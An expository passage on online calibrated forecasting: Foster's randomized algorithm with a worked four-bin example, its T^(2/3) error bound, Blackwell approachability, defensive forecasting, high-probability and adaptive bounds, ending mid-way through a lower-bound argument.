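The 1999 article misprints the second rule. It defines the pair as bins i − 1 and i, but then has the forecaster choose between the midpoints of bins i and i + 1. With four bins, this could require a forecast of 1.125. Foster's proof uses the right bins, and Carvajal (2009) corrects the rule in *Statistical calibration*. The published correction also contained a typographical error, which the repository version of the article fixes.

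### Eight rounds with four bins

With m = 4, the possible forecasts are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Suppose the forecaster picks the lowest one when several bins have no violation, and the outcomes are 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. In rounds 5 and 6 she has to draw at random, and in the table she draws 0.375 both times.

| Round | Probabilities of the forecasts | Forecast | Outcome | Violation of that bin afterwards | Sum of all squared violations |
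|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 for certain | 0.125 | 1 | excess 0.75 | 0.5625 |
| 2 | 0.375 for certain | 0.375 | 0 | deficit 0.25 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 0.625 for certain | 0.625 | 0 | deficit 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.875 for certain | 0.875 | 0 | deficit 0.75 | 1.4375 |
| 5 | 0.125 with 1/4, 0.375 with 3/4 | 0.375 | 0 | deficit 0.5 | 1.625 |
| 6 | 0.125 with 2/5, 0.375 with 3/5 | 0.375 | 1 | none | 1.375 |
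| 7 | 0.375 for certain | 0.375 | 1 | none | 1.375 |
| 8 | 0.375 for certain | 0.375 | 1 | excess 0.5 | 1.625 |

In the first four rounds the forecaster tries each bin once, and each ends up with a violation. Before round 5, the first bin has an excess of 0.75 and the second a deficit of 0.25, so she states 0.125 with probability 0.25/(0.75 + 0.25) = 1/4. Before round 6, the deficit has grown to 0.5, so this probability rises to 0.5/(0.75 + 0.5) = 2/5.

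The outcome of round 6 brings the frequency in the second bin to 1/3, which is inside the bin's interval. The forecaster then states 0.375 until outcomes of 1 raise the frequency above 1/2. After round 8, the second bin has an excess of 0.5 and the third a deficit of 0.5, so in round 9 she tosses a fair coin to choose between 0.375 and 0.625.

Her forecasts have moved up after a run of ones because she corrects old errors, not because she tries to predict anything. Foster and Hart therefore suggest that "backcasting" would be a better name than "forecasting" for methods of this kind.

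### Why the squared violations grow slowly

The proof tracks the sum of the squared violations over all the bins. When a bin's violation goes from 100 to 101, this sum grows by 201, so it could in principle reach order $T^2$. The forecaster's draw makes such increases and the corresponding decreases cancel on average. Given the history, the expected increase in the sum in each round is at most 1, whichever outcome the adversary picks.

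Under the first rule, the forecaster uses a bin with no violation. One outcome changes the bin's excess and deficit by less than 1 each, so the new violation and its square are both below 1.

Under the second rule, write E for the excess of the left bin, D for the deficit of the right bin, and c for the edge that their intervals share. If she draws the left bin, its excess changes from E to E + (y − c). Its new violation is at most the absolute value of this number, for one of two reasons:

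- If the new excess is positive or zero, it is the violation.
- If the new excess is negative, the bin may now have a deficit. The excess and the deficit add up to a negative number, so the deficit is smaller than the absolute value of the excess.

The squared violation of the left bin is therefore at most

$$\bigl(E + (y-c)\bigr)^2 = E^2 + 2E(y-c) + (y-c)^2.$$

If she draws the right bin, its deficit changes from D to D + (c − y), and the same reasoning gives at most $D^2 + 2D(c-y) + (c-y)^2$.

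Only the middle terms can be large, because they contain the accumulated violations E and D. Averaged over the draw, they come to

$$\frac{D}{E+D}\cdot 2E(y-c) \;+\; \frac{E}{E+D}\cdot 2D(c-y) \;=\; 0.$$

The expected increase is then at most $(y-c)^2$, which is below 1.

The middle terms cancel for both y = 0 and y = 1, so the forecaster doesn't need to know the conditional mean $e_t$. The adversary must still choose the outcome without seeing the draw. Otherwise, he could choose 1 when the left bin is drawn and 0 when the right bin is drawn, which would make the middle term positive every time.

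Round 5 of the example can serve as a check. The shared edge is 0.25, and the sum of squares before the round is 1.4375.

- If the outcome is 0, the sum falls by 0.3125 when she draws 0.125 and rises by 0.1875 when she draws 0.375. With probabilities 1/4 and 3/4, the expected increase is 0.0625, exactly 0.25².
- If the outcome is 1, the sum rises by 1.6875 when she draws 0.125 and falls by 0.0625 when she draws 0.375. The expected increase is 0.375, below the bound of 0.75², or 0.5625.

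The sum of squares starts at zero, so after T rounds

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{i=1}^m V_i^2\Bigr] \le T.$$

### From the squares to the calibration error

The calibration error adds up absolute residuals, not squared violations, so the proof needs two more steps.

The first step goes from the squares to the violations themselves. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of m numbers is at most the square root of m times the sum of their squares. In the example the four violations after round 8 are 0.75, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.75. They sum to 2.5, and the inequality gives $\sqrt{4 \times 1.625}$, about 2.55. The mean of a square root is at most the square root of the mean, so

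$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{i=1}^m V_i\Bigr] \le \sqrt{m\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{i=1}^m V_i^2\Bigr]} \le \sqrt{mT}.$$

The second step goes from the violations to the residuals. The residual $R(M_i)$ compares the outcomes with the midpoint, and the midpoint is 1/(2m) away from either edge. Over $n_i$ rounds this distance adds up to $n_i/(2m)$, so $R(M_i) = E_i + n_i/(2m)$ and $-R(M_i) = D_i + n_i/(2m)$. The absolute value is the larger of the two:

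$$|R(M_i)| = \frac{n_i}{2m} + \max(E_i, D_i).$$

The counts $n_i$ sum to T, and $\max(E_i, D_i)$ is never larger than the violation $V_i$. Summing over the bins gives

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \frac{T}{2m} + \sum_{i=1}^m \max(E_i, D_i) \;\le\; \frac{T}{2m} + \sum_{i=1}^m V_i.$$

Foster states the equality in terms of averages and concludes that the average error converges to 1/(2m), but the equality implies only that the average error is at most 1/(2m) plus a term that vanishes. If the frequency in a bin is well inside its interval, both $E_i$ and $D_i$ are negative and the error is smaller.

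Taking expectations and using the bound on the violations gives the finite-sample result:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ECE}] \le \frac{T}{2m} + \sqrt{mT}.$$

In the eight-round example, the residuals of the four bins are 0.875, 1.125, −0.625 and −0.875, so the calibration error is 3.5. The formula also gives 3.5, since T/(2m) is 1 and the violations sum to 2.5. The general bound for eight rounds and four bins is about 6.7.

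### How many bins to use

The first term of the bound is the same rounding cost as in the minimax proof, and narrower intervals reduce it.

The second term grows with m because the proof limits the sum of the squared violations, and that limit allows a larger total violation when the adversary spreads it across more bins. Suppose the squares sum to 1,000. One bin could then have a violation of about 32. Ten bins could have violations of 10 each, for a total of 100, and a hundred bins could have about 3.2 each, for a total of about 316.

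For a horizon of 1,000 rounds, the two terms are as follows.

| Bins m | Rounding, T/(2m) | Violations, √(mT) | Violation per bin if all are equal | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 44.7 | 22.4 | 294.7 |
| 5 | 100 | 70.7 | 14.1 | 170.7 |
| 10 | 50 | 100 | 10 | 150 |
| 20 | 25 | 141.4 | 7.1 | 166.4 |
| 50 | 10 | 223.6 | 4.5 | 233.6 |
| 100 | 5 | 316.2 | 3.2 | 321.2 |

Setting the derivative of the bound with respect to $m$ to zero gives $m = T^{1/3}$. The rounding term is then $\tfrac12 T^{2/3}$ and the violation term is $T^{2/3}$, which add up to $\tfrac32 T^{2/3}$. When $T^{1/3}$ isn't a whole number, rounding it changes the bound only slightly. The bound is fairly flat near its minimum, so doubling the number of bins from 10 to 20 raises it by about 11 percent.

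The minimax argument gave a bound of 100 for the same horizon and the same ten bins. The difference comes from the squared terms. A forecaster who knows $e_t$ faces only the variance of the outcome, which is at most 1/4. Foster's forecaster doesn't know $e_t$, and the outcome may be almost 1 away from the edge she forecasts around, so the proof has to allow for a square of nearly 1. This roughly fourfold increase in the square doubles the violation term. She needs about 3.4 million rounds to guarantee an average error of 0.01, compared with one million under Hart's bound.

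In return, the forecaster computes very little. For a million rounds, she uses a hundred bins and checks at most two hundred totals before each forecast.

Like some other early articles, Foster's left out the rate. Foster and colleagues remark that the economists who presented the early algorithms "didn't compute rates but merely checked that the limit went to zero". Zhang now describes balancing $\sqrt{mT}$ against T/m as one way to reach the classical exponent, and credits the argument to Foster's article.

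### Why the squares have to be bounded together

The exponent of 2/3 depends on bounding the sum of the squares over all bins at once. The squares sum to at most $T$ on average, so the expected violation of any single bin is at most $\sqrt{T}$. Adding this bound over the $m$ bins gives $m\sqrt{T}$, which is weaker than the $\sqrt{mT}$ from the joint argument.

Each of the separate bounds is correct, but they can't all be tight in the same game. A violation of $\sqrt{T}$ in one bin accounts for the whole bound on the sum of squares, leaving nothing for the other bins. With a thousand rounds and ten bins, the separate bounds allow ten violations of about 32, whose squares would sum to 10,000, but the expected sum is at most 1,000.

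The weaker bound on the error, $T/(2m) + m\sqrt{T}$, is smallest with about $T^{1/4}/\sqrt2$ bins, where it equals $\sqrt2\,T^{3/4}$. For a thousand rounds, this gives four bins and a bound of about 251, compared with 150 for the stronger bound. The gap widens with the horizon, and guaranteeing an average error of 0.01 now takes 400 million rounds. Hart notes the same loss in the minimax proof, where replacing each bin's count by $T$, instead of using the fact that the counts sum to $T$, raises the horizon needed for an average error of $1/N$ from $N^3$ to $N^4$.

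Measuring violations from the bin edges also matters. Foster and Hart illustrate their approach with a simpler procedure that uses the residuals themselves. The forecaster randomizes between two neighbouring forecasts whose residuals have opposite signs, with weights that balance the residuals. But each residual changes by the outcome minus its own bin's forecast, and the two forecasts differ by 1/m, so the middle terms don't cancel completely. The remainder is up to 1/m times the size of a residual, and it can accumulate over the whole game.

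Foster and Hart report that the average error of this version is of order $1/\sqrt m$, compared with $1/(2m)$ for Foster's edges. Combined with the $\sqrt{mT}$ term, this again gives an exponent of 3/4. Foster's algorithm measures the left bin's excess and the right bin's deficit from the same point $c$, so there is no remainder.

Foster and Hart's final procedure brings the limiting bound on the average error back to 1/(2m) in another way. The forecaster balances each bin's average error, which is its residual divided by its number of rounds, and the proof tracks the squared calibration score. No procedure that forecasts multiples of 1/m can achieve a better bound. An adversary who makes each outcome a 1 with probability 1/(2m) forces that much error, because this probability is halfway between the two lowest forecasts, 0 and 1/m.

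### Blackwell's approachability theorem

Foster's proof is a special case of a theorem in Blackwell's *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs* (1956), which covers games whose payoffs are vectors, or lists of numbers. In an ordinary zero-sum game the payoff is one number, and the minimax theorem gives the average payoff a player can guarantee. When the payoff is a vector, a player may have several aims, and progress on one can undo progress on another. Blackwell therefore asks whether the player can steer the average payoff towards a given set of vectors.

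A set C is approachable if the first player has a strategy that makes the distance between the average payoff and C go to zero with probability one, whatever the second player does. *A Geometric Proof of Calibration* (Mannor and Stoltz, 2009) states Blackwell's theorem for closed convex sets, which contain their boundary and every line segment between two of their points. According to the theorem, such a set C is approachable if and only if, for every randomized choice q of the second player, the first player has a randomized reply whose expected payoff against q lies in C. This condition concerns a single round in which the first player knows q, but it guarantees a strategy for the repeated game, in which she doesn't.

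The strategy has a geometric description. Suppose that the average payoff so far is a point a outside C, and let b be the point of C closest to a. The plane through b at right angles to the segment from a to b has a on one side and all of C on the other. The first player randomizes so that her expected next payoff c lies on the plane or on C's side of it, whatever the opponent chooses:

$$(c - b)\cdot(a - b) \le 0.$$

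The new payoff then pulls the average towards C, apart from a small overshoot that shrinks as the rounds accumulate.

In Foster's game, the payoff vector has 2m entries, an excess and a deficit for each bin. When the forecast is $M_i$ and the outcome is y, the excess entry of bin i is y − i/m, its deficit entry is (i − 1)/m − y, and all other entries are zero. The target C is the set of vectors with no positive entry. If the average payoff lies in C, no bin has a violation.

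The closest point b is a with each positive entry replaced by zero, so a − b contains the violations divided by the number of rounds so far. Since b is zero wherever a − b is not, their dot product is zero, and Blackwell's condition reduces to $c \cdot (a - b) \le 0$. Under the second rule, the left side is a positive multiple of the sum of the middle terms of the squares, and the forecaster's weights make it zero. Under the first rule, it is zero because the forecaster picks a bin with no violation.

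The squared distance from the average payoff to C is the sum of squared violations divided by $T^2$, so its expected value is at most 1/T. This bound doesn't depend on the number of bins because, as Mannor and Stoltz explain in their own version, each payoff vector is zero except in the entries of one bin, so its length stays bounded however many bins there are. The number of bins matters only when we use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to convert this distance into a sum over bins.

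Carvajal shortens Foster's argument by using Greenwald and coauthors' version of the theorem, which is designed for targets defined by the signs of the entries. The condition that the middle terms not be positive also appears outside approachability, for instance in defensive forecasting, which Perdomo and Recht survey.

Approachability is closely related to regret, the amount by which a player's total loss exceeds that of the best fixed action in hindsight. A no-regret algorithm keeps regret small relative to the number of rounds. *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent* (2010) proves that any no-regret algorithm can be converted into a strategy for approaching a set, and that any such strategy can be converted into a no-regret algorithm. It applies this result to calibrated forecasting.

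### Other algorithms built on the same idea

Fudenberg and Levine (1999), in *An Easier Way to Calibrate*, also keep a sum of squares from growing, but they solve a small game in each round instead of using fixed weights. The forecaster first states every allowed probability K times. She then treats each round as a separate zero-sum game in which she picks a forecast and the opponent picks an outcome. The payoff is the resulting increase in the sum, over all bins, of each bin's count times the squared gap between its frequency and its forecast.

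If she knew the probabilities of the next outcome, she could choose the closest forecast. Fudenberg and Levine show that the expected cost would then rise by at most

$$\frac{1}{K+1} + \lambda^2,$$

where λ is the largest distance from any probability distribution over the outcomes to the nearest allowed forecast. The first part is the effect of a single outcome on the frequency in a bin with at least K rounds, and limiting it is the purpose of the opening phase. By the minimax theorem, she can achieve the same bound without knowing the probabilities.

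Hart applies the minimax theorem once, to the whole game. Fudenberg and Levine apply it one round at a time, so when forecasting rain or no rain, each game has only m forecasts and two outcomes. They point out that their analysis doesn't give the optimal strategy, but a computer can easily find it in a game this small.

Their theorem covers the limit as the number of rounds goes to infinity. At a fixed horizon, the best exponent that the same bound gives for any choice of K and m is 4/5, once the error from the opening phase is added. The bound allows an increase of 1/(K + 1) in every later round, so K has to be large, which makes the opening phase long.

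Mannor and Stoltz apply Blackwell's theorem directly, for any finite number of outcomes. The forecaster picks each forecast from a grid of probability distributions over the outcomes, fine enough that every distribution is within ε of a grid point. The payoff for a bin is the forecast minus the outcome, and the target is the set of vectors whose bins have a total error of at most ε. This target meets Blackwell's condition because a forecaster who knows the opponent's distribution q can state the nearest grid point, which keeps her expected error to at most ε.

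The proof is shorter than Foster's, but the forecaster must do more computation. In each round she finds the closest point of the target and then solves a linear program, an optimization problem with linear constraints. Mannor and Stoltz regard Foster's algorithm as a clever special form of their procedure for two outcomes, in which explicit weights replace this computation.

They are also why the forecaster can't avoid randomizing by stating the average of her possible forecasts. In round 5 of the example, that average is 0.3125, which isn't an allowed forecast. If she rounded it to an allowed one, the whole outcome would go into one bin, but the proof needs each of the two bins to receive it with the right probability. Rounding would also make her a deterministic forecaster, whom the adversary can defeat.

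With A possible outcomes, Mannor and Stoltz obtain an average error of order $T^{-1/(A+1)}$, up to a logarithmic factor. For two outcomes, this matches the exponent of 2/3 for the total error. For three outcomes, such as rain, snow and dry weather, the exponent of the total rises to 3/4. The forecasts form a two-dimensional grid, so halving the distance between neighbouring forecasts requires four times as many bins, compared with twice as many for two outcomes. Mannor and Stoltz believed these were the first rates for more than two outcomes.

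## Guarantees for a single run, an unknown horizon and easier sequences

The bounds so far limit the calibration error averaged over the forecaster's random draws, but a weather service has only one record, made with one set of draws. With a thousand rounds and ten bins, Foster's algorithm limits the expected error to at most 150. That bound alone would allow an error of 100 in seventeen runs out of eighteen and the worst possible error, 1,000, in the other.

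Markov's inequality gives a weak guarantee for a single run. A nonnegative quantity reaches k times its mean with probability at most 1/k, so the error reaches 300 with probability at most 1/2. The forecaster would rather pick a small failure probability δ, such as 0.01, and have a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ.

### The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality

Let $X_1, \dots, X_T$ be random terms, one per round. Suppose that, given everything that happened before it, each term has mean zero and lies in an interval of length at most 2. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality states that for every λ > 0

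$$\Pr\bigl(|X_1 + \dots + X_T| \ge \lambda\bigr) \le 2\,e^{-\lambda^2/(2T)}.$$

Setting the right side equal to δ and solving for λ shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the sum is no larger in size than

$$\sqrt{2T\ln(2/\delta)}.$$

For a thousand rounds and δ = 0.01, this is 103. Reducing the failure probability δ to 0.0001 raises it only to 141, because δ enters through a logarithm.

The terms need not be independent. An adaptive adversary can use earlier draws to influence later terms, and the inequality still applies as long as each term has mean zero given the earlier draws. The running total of such terms is a martingale.

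The inequality controls only the noise from the random draws, so something else has to keep the rest of the error small in every run. Defensive forecasting is a convenient example because it handles these two parts of the error in separate steps. The forecaster first computes a number deterministically and then rounds it at random.

### Choosing a forecast that cancels past errors

Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2005), in *Defensive Forecasting*, add a third player, Skeptic, who bets against the forecasts. Before each round, Skeptic announces a continuous function S that sets the size and direction of the bet for every possible forecast p. Once the outcome y is known, Skeptic's capital changes by S(p)(y − p). If the capital grows large, the forecasts disagree with the outcomes.

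The forecaster can prevent Skeptic from ever gaining, whatever the outcome. If S is positive everywhere, she forecasts 1, so that y − p can't be positive. If S is negative everywhere, she forecasts 0. Otherwise, because S is continuous, it is zero at some point, and she forecasts that point.

To get calibrated forecasts, she imagines a Skeptic who bets on her past errors continuing:

$$S_t(p) = \sum_{s<t} k(p, p_s)\,(y_s - p_s).$$

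The kernel k(p, p′) determines how much an error made at forecast p′ counts against a forecast of p. Perdomo and Recht use

$$k(p,p') = \tfrac12\min(p,p')^2 + \tfrac12\min(1-p,\,1-p')^2 + \tfrac56.$$

Suppose the outcomes are 0, 1, 1. There are no errors before round 1, so S is zero everywhere and the rule forecasts 1. The outcome 0 makes S negative everywhere, so the second forecast is 0. The outcome 1 gives $S_3(p) = \tfrac12 - p$, and the third forecast is its root, 1/2. After another 1, the root moves to about 0.979. The forecasts change sharply between rounds because this kernel lies between 5/6 and 4/3, so an error at a distant forecast counts almost as much as one nearby.

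The forecaster can find the root by bisection, repeatedly halving the interval from 0 to 1 and keeping the half in which S changes sign. Vovk and colleagues used ten halvings and a bell-shaped kernel with a width parameter of 0.01. On a thousand simulated fair coin tosses, their forecasts were almost indistinguishable from those of Laplace's rule, which forecasts roughly the frequency of ones so far. They then added a thousand zeros followed by a thousand ones. The forecasts fell fairly quickly during the zeros and paused around 0.5 as they rose during the ones.

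These forecasts are deterministic, so the threshold adversary can still force a calibration error of at least T/2. Vovk and colleagues show that against this adversary the forecasts converge to 0.5, with some just below it and some just above. Skeptic can't profit from this, because a continuous S can't take sharply different values on the two sides. The forecaster has to randomize to satisfy the stricter test that sorts forecasts into exact bins.

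### Rounding at random to a grid

Perdomo and Recht simplify a procedure of Kakade and Foster. The forecaster computes $p_t$ by root finding and announces one of the two neighbouring multiples of 1/N. Later roots depend on the unrounded values of $p_t$.

For each grid point n/N, let $w_n$ be the weight function that equals 1 at n/N, falls linearly to 0 at the neighbouring grid points, and is 0 beyond them. If the forecaster rounds $p_t$ to n/N with probability $w_n(p_t)$, the announced forecast equals $p_t$ on average.

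The published rule swaps the two probabilities. With N = 20 and $p_t$ = 0.89, it announces 0.9 with probability 0.2 and 0.85 with probability 0.8, for an average of 0.86. The tent weights in the proof require 0.9 with probability 0.8 and 0.85 with probability 0.2, which average to 0.89.

With the probabilities corrected, the proof bounds each bin in three parts.

**Past errors.** Because the forecaster cancels them, the tent-weighted sum of $y_t - p_t$ around each grid point is small in every run. It is at most $\sqrt{4T/3}$ times a factor that measures how steep the tent is, about $\sqrt{2N}$. (The same argument keeps the smooth calibration error at order $\sqrt T$ without any rounding.)

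Each actual bin differs from its tent-weighted version only through the random draws used for rounding, so the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality bounds the difference. Allowing the bound for each of the N + 1 bins a failure probability of δ/(N + 1) keeps the probability that any of them fails at or below δ.

Rounding can move a forecast by up to 1/N in a round, although the proof assumes at most 1/(2N). With N = 20, for example, 0.89 can move to 0.85, a distance of 0.04, while 1/(2N) is 0.025. The result still holds because long moves are unlikely. A grid point at distance x is chosen with probability 1 − Nx, so it adds x(1 − Nx), which is at most 1/(4N), to the expected distance.

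Their Proposition 8.1 therefore stands. With probability at least 1 − δ, every bin satisfies

$$|R(n/N)| \le \sqrt{T}\left(\sqrt{\frac{8N+2}{3}} + \sqrt{2\ln\frac{2(N+1)}{\delta}}\right) + \frac{T}{2N}.$$

### From each bin to the whole error

With $N = T^{1/3}$, the right side is of order $T^{2/3}$. Perdomo and Recht compare this with the rate of most sequential calibration algorithms, but their proposition bounds the error in each bin separately, and the calibration error is the sum over all bins. For a million rounds, N = 100 and δ = 0.01, each bin's bound is about 25,800. The bounds for all 101 bins add up to about 2.6 million, which is more than the largest possible error.

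Part of the excess is easy to remove. Each round falls in only one bin, so the rounding distances over all bins add up to at most T/N, not to N + 1 copies of T/(2N). The other two parts still have to be added over the bins, which leaves a total of order

$$N^{3/2}\sqrt T + \frac{T}{N},$$

apart from logarithms. The best choice is about $N = T^{1/5}$, and the exponent is then only 4/5.

A different kernel brings the exponent down to 2/3. The root-finding method works with any finite list of continuous weights, and the forecaster can use the tents themselves. Let $A_n$ be the sum of $w_n(p_s)(y_s - p_s)$ over past rounds. The function whose root she needs becomes

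$$S_t(p) = \sum_n w_n(p)\,A_n,$$

which simply joins the values $A_0, \dots, A_N$ by straight lines. If its root lies between n/N and (n + 1)/N, she rounds down with probability $|A_{n+1}|/(|A_n| + |A_{n+1}|)$. This has the same form as the weights in Foster's algorithm.

The squares can now be bounded together:

1. The sum of the $A_n^2$ grows by at most 1 per round, in every run. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the $|A_n|$ add up to at most $\sqrt{(N+1)T}$.
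2. A forecast that lies a fraction u of the way between two grid points moves by 2u(1 − u)/N on average, which is at most 1/(2N). Over the game this adds at most T/(2N).
3. The calibration error is the largest total that the residuals can give when each receives a plus or a minus sign. There are $2^{N+1}$ ways to assign the signs. For any one of them, the rounding noise is a single sum to which Azuma–Hoeffding applies. Allowing each a failure probability of $\delta/2^{N+1}$ covers them all.

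With probability at least 1 − δ, then,

$$\mathrm{ECE} \le \frac{T}{2N} + \sqrt{(N+1)T} + \sqrt{2T\bigl((N+1)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)\bigr)}.$$

For a million rounds and N = 100, the error is at most about 27,300 in 99 runs out of 100, and at most about 28,000 in all but one run in a million. Foster's algorithm has a smaller bound at this horizon, 15,000, but it applies only to the mean error.

*Efficient Swap Multicalibration of Elicitable Properties* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) also obtains an exponent of 2/3 for the whole sum with probability 1 − δ, up to logarithmic factors. Its theorem covers multicalibration, a harder task that requires calibrated forecasts within each of many overlapping groups of cases. Ordinary calibration is the special case with a single group.

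### When the forecaster doesn't know the horizon

The best number of bins depends on T. A forecaster who doesn't know when the game will end can play in blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on. At the start of each block she clears her running totals and chooses the best number of bins for that block's length.

By the triangle inequality, the calibration error of the whole game is at most the sum of the errors of the blocks. If the bin of 0.5 has a residual of 3 in one block and −2 in the next, its residual over both is 1, but it adds 3 + 2 = 5 to the sum. The bound for a forecaster who restarts in each block can therefore be larger than her actual error.

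Suppose her error in a block of length L is at most $c\,L^{2/3}$. If the last block has planned length $2^K$, the total is at most

$$c\sum_{k=0}^{K} (2^k)^{2/3} \;\le\; \frac{c\,(2^K)^{2/3}}{1 - 2^{-2/3}} \;\approx\; 2.7\,c\,(2^K)^{2/3}.$$

The earlier blocks contain $2^K - 1$ rounds, so T is at least $2^K$, and the total is at most about $2.7\,c\,T^{2/3}$, with the same exponent as before. This still holds if the game ends in the middle of a block, because the bound for a fixed number of bins only grows with the number of rounds.

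With Foster's algorithm, the constant rises from 1.5 to about 4.05 when the horizon is unknown. At a million rounds, summing over the actual blocks gives a somewhat better bound of about 26,400, compared with 15,000 for a forecaster who knew the horizon.

For a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ, she also has to divide δ among an unknown number of blocks. She can allow block k, counting from 0, a failure probability of δ/((k + 1)(k + 2)). These probabilities add up to at most δ however long the game lasts, and dividing δ this way loosens the bound only slightly because δ appears inside a logarithm.

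### How stable the outcomes are

A bound that holds against every adversary can be loose for ordinary data. Suppose each outcome is an independent toss of the same biased coin. Liu, Luo and Ratliff (2026), in *Adaptive Calibration in Non-Stationary Environments*, analyse a forecaster who plays in blocks of doubling length and, throughout each block, predicts the frequency of ones in the previous block. With high probability, her calibration error is of order $\sqrt T$ up to a logarithmic factor, which is much smaller than $T^{2/3}$. No method can achieve a smaller order than $\sqrt T$ for all coins.

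The method fails against an adversary, who can alternate blocks of ones and zeros. The forecaster then predicts 0 throughout the blocks of ones and 1 throughout the blocks of zeros, and her calibration error is close to T.

Liu and colleagues look for a forecaster who does well in both situations without knowing which one she faces. They measure how far the data are from a single coin by

$$C = \min_{0 \le q \le 1}\,\sum_{t=1}^{T} |e_t - q|,$$

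where $e_t$ is again the conditional mean. The best q is a median of the $e_t$. For a single coin C is zero. If the probability of rain is 0.3 on 900 days and 0.8 on the other 100, C is 50. It is never more than T/2, since q = 1/2 is within 1/2 of every probability.

C does not measure whether a person could see a pattern. A sequence that strictly alternates between 0 and 1 has the maximal C of T/2, because each $e_t$ is then 0 or 1.

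Apart from logarithmic factors, their bound is

$$\sqrt T + (TC)^{1/3}.$$

It is of order $\sqrt T$ when C is at most about $\sqrt T$, and of order $T^{2/3}$ when C is proportional to T. The table gives the values for a million rounds, without constants or logarithms.

| C | Bound on the error | Number of intervals N |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 3,150 | 464 |
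| 100,000 | 5,640 | 215 |
| 500,000 | 8,940 | 126 |

With the missing logarithmic factors included, the bound for C = 0 is of order $\sqrt{T\,\ln(T/\delta)\,\ln T}$. With δ = 0.01 and a constant of 1, that is about 16,000 at a million rounds, slightly more than the 15,000 that Foster's algorithm guarantees on average against any adversary. The proved bound for stable data is smaller than Foster's only at longer horizons.

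### An algorithm that adapts

The algorithm comes from Hu and colleagues, and only the number of intervals and the analysis are new. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into N equal intervals and keeps two weights for each. One weight grows with evidence that forecasts in the interval have been too high, and the other with evidence that they have been too low. A standard method for learning from expert advice updates the weights.

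In each round the forecaster looks for two adjacent points, 1/T apart, such that the evidence indicates that the left one is too low and the right one is too high. She draws one of them at random, with probabilities that balance the evidence at the two points, and announces the right end of the interval that contains it. If the evidence indicates that even 0 is too high, she uses 0, and if it indicates that even 1 is too low, she uses 1.

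Liu and colleagues prove that on stable data the rounds can't spread evenly over all N intervals. The usual analysis allows them to, which makes the noise of order $\sqrt{NT}$. Let q be the median of the $e_t$. When C is zero, the forecaster uses an interval at distance d from q only about $1/d^2$ times, up to a logarithmic factor, before the evidence against that interval becomes too strong. Ignoring the logarithmic factor, that is about 25 times at a distance of 0.2 and 2,500 times at 0.02.

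An interval used n times contributes noise of order $\sqrt n$, so one at distance d contributes about 1/d. The distances are roughly 1/N, 2/N, 3/N and so on, and the contributions add up to about N, again up to a logarithm. When C is positive the adversary can make the forecaster use distant intervals more often, which adds a term of order $\sqrt{NC}$. Together with the rounding cost and the noise close to q, the error is of order

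$$\sqrt T + \frac{T}{N} + N + \sqrt{NC}.$$

Taking N to be the smaller of $\sqrt T$ and $(T^2/C)^{1/3}$ gives the bound. Stable data allow a much finer grid because the forecaster rarely uses most of its points.

### What the forecaster has to know

Choosing N this way requires knowing C, which depends on probabilities that the forecaster never sees. She can instead rely on her own calibration error, which she does see. She starts with a guess of 8 for C and runs the algorithm until her error exceeds the bound for that guess. She then multiplies the guess by 8 and restarts. The triangle inequality again bounds the total error, and the number of restarts is at most logarithmic in C.

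Liu and colleagues add tests for a second kind of regularity. Let W be the number of stretches over which $e_t$ stays constant. Before trying each new guess, the forecaster makes several runs that assume C = 0. If the error in such a run grows too large for a constant $e_t$, then $e_t$ has almost certainly changed during the run, so there can't be many more failed runs than changes. The final bound is the smaller of $\sqrt T + (TC)^{1/3}$ and $\sqrt{WT}$, up to logarithmic factors.

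Either formula can be far better than the other. If the probability is 0.2 for half a million rounds and 0.8 for the next half million, W is 2 and C is 300,000. The first formula gives about 7,700 and the second about 1,400. If the probability changes slightly in every round but stays between 0.499 and 0.501, C is at most 1,000 and the first formula gives at most 2,000, but W is a million and the second formula gives no useful bound.

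The forecaster still has to supply T and δ. Restarting in blocks of doubling length removes the need for T here too, because the values of C for the blocks add up to at most C for the whole game, but it makes the constants larger.

*Instance-Adaptive Online Multicalibration* (Huang, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2026) reached similar bounds at the same time, using a grid that changes during play. The forecaster begins with one interval, from 0 to 1, so she must forecast 1/2. She splits an interval of width w in half after using it about $1/w^2$ times, up to a logarithmic factor, because by then its rounding error, about w per use, has caught up with its noise and narrower intervals start to help. The grid therefore stays coarse in regions she rarely uses.

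The first version of Huang and colleagues' paper had a bound in terms of W, and the first version of Liu and colleagues' paper had one in terms of C. After reading each other's work, each group found that its method gives both bounds. Huang and colleagues' algorithm also takes T as an input. Against the worst adversary, both algorithms' bounds have an exponent of 2/3, which is larger than the exponents researchers have proved since 2024.

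The gain from stable data is larger when there are more than two outcomes. For n possible outcomes, *Instance-Adaptive Online Multiclass Multicalibration* (Huang, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2026) gives a worst-case exponent of n/(n + 1), the same as in Mannor and Stoltz's earlier bound. For ten outcomes the exponent is 10/11, so halving the average error would take about 2,000 times as many rounds. If the outcome probabilities stay fixed, the 2026 algorithm reduces the error to order $\sqrt{nT}$, up to logarithms, and four times as many rounds are enough.

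## How much error an adversary can force

A forecaster can keep her expected error at or below order $T^{2/3}$. How much lower she can go depends on how much error an adversary can force even when she knows his full method and plays the best reply. His advantages are that she can't foresee his random draws and that he may react to her forecasts.

### Fair coin flips

The simplest adversary tosses a fair coin in every round. If the forecaster always states 1/2, she has a single bin, and her error is the distance between the number of ones and T/2. The mean error is about $\sqrt{T/(2\pi)} \approx 0.4\sqrt T$, or 12.6 for a thousand rounds.

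The forecaster might do better by moving her forecasts slightly up or down to offset earlier errors, so a lower bound has to cover this strategy too. A short argument covers it by comparing the calibration error with two weighted sums of the residuals. If each bin gets a weight between −1 and 1, the weighted sum of the residuals is never larger than the calibration error. Let $D = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t |p_t - \tfrac12|\right]$ be the expected total distance of her forecasts from 1/2.

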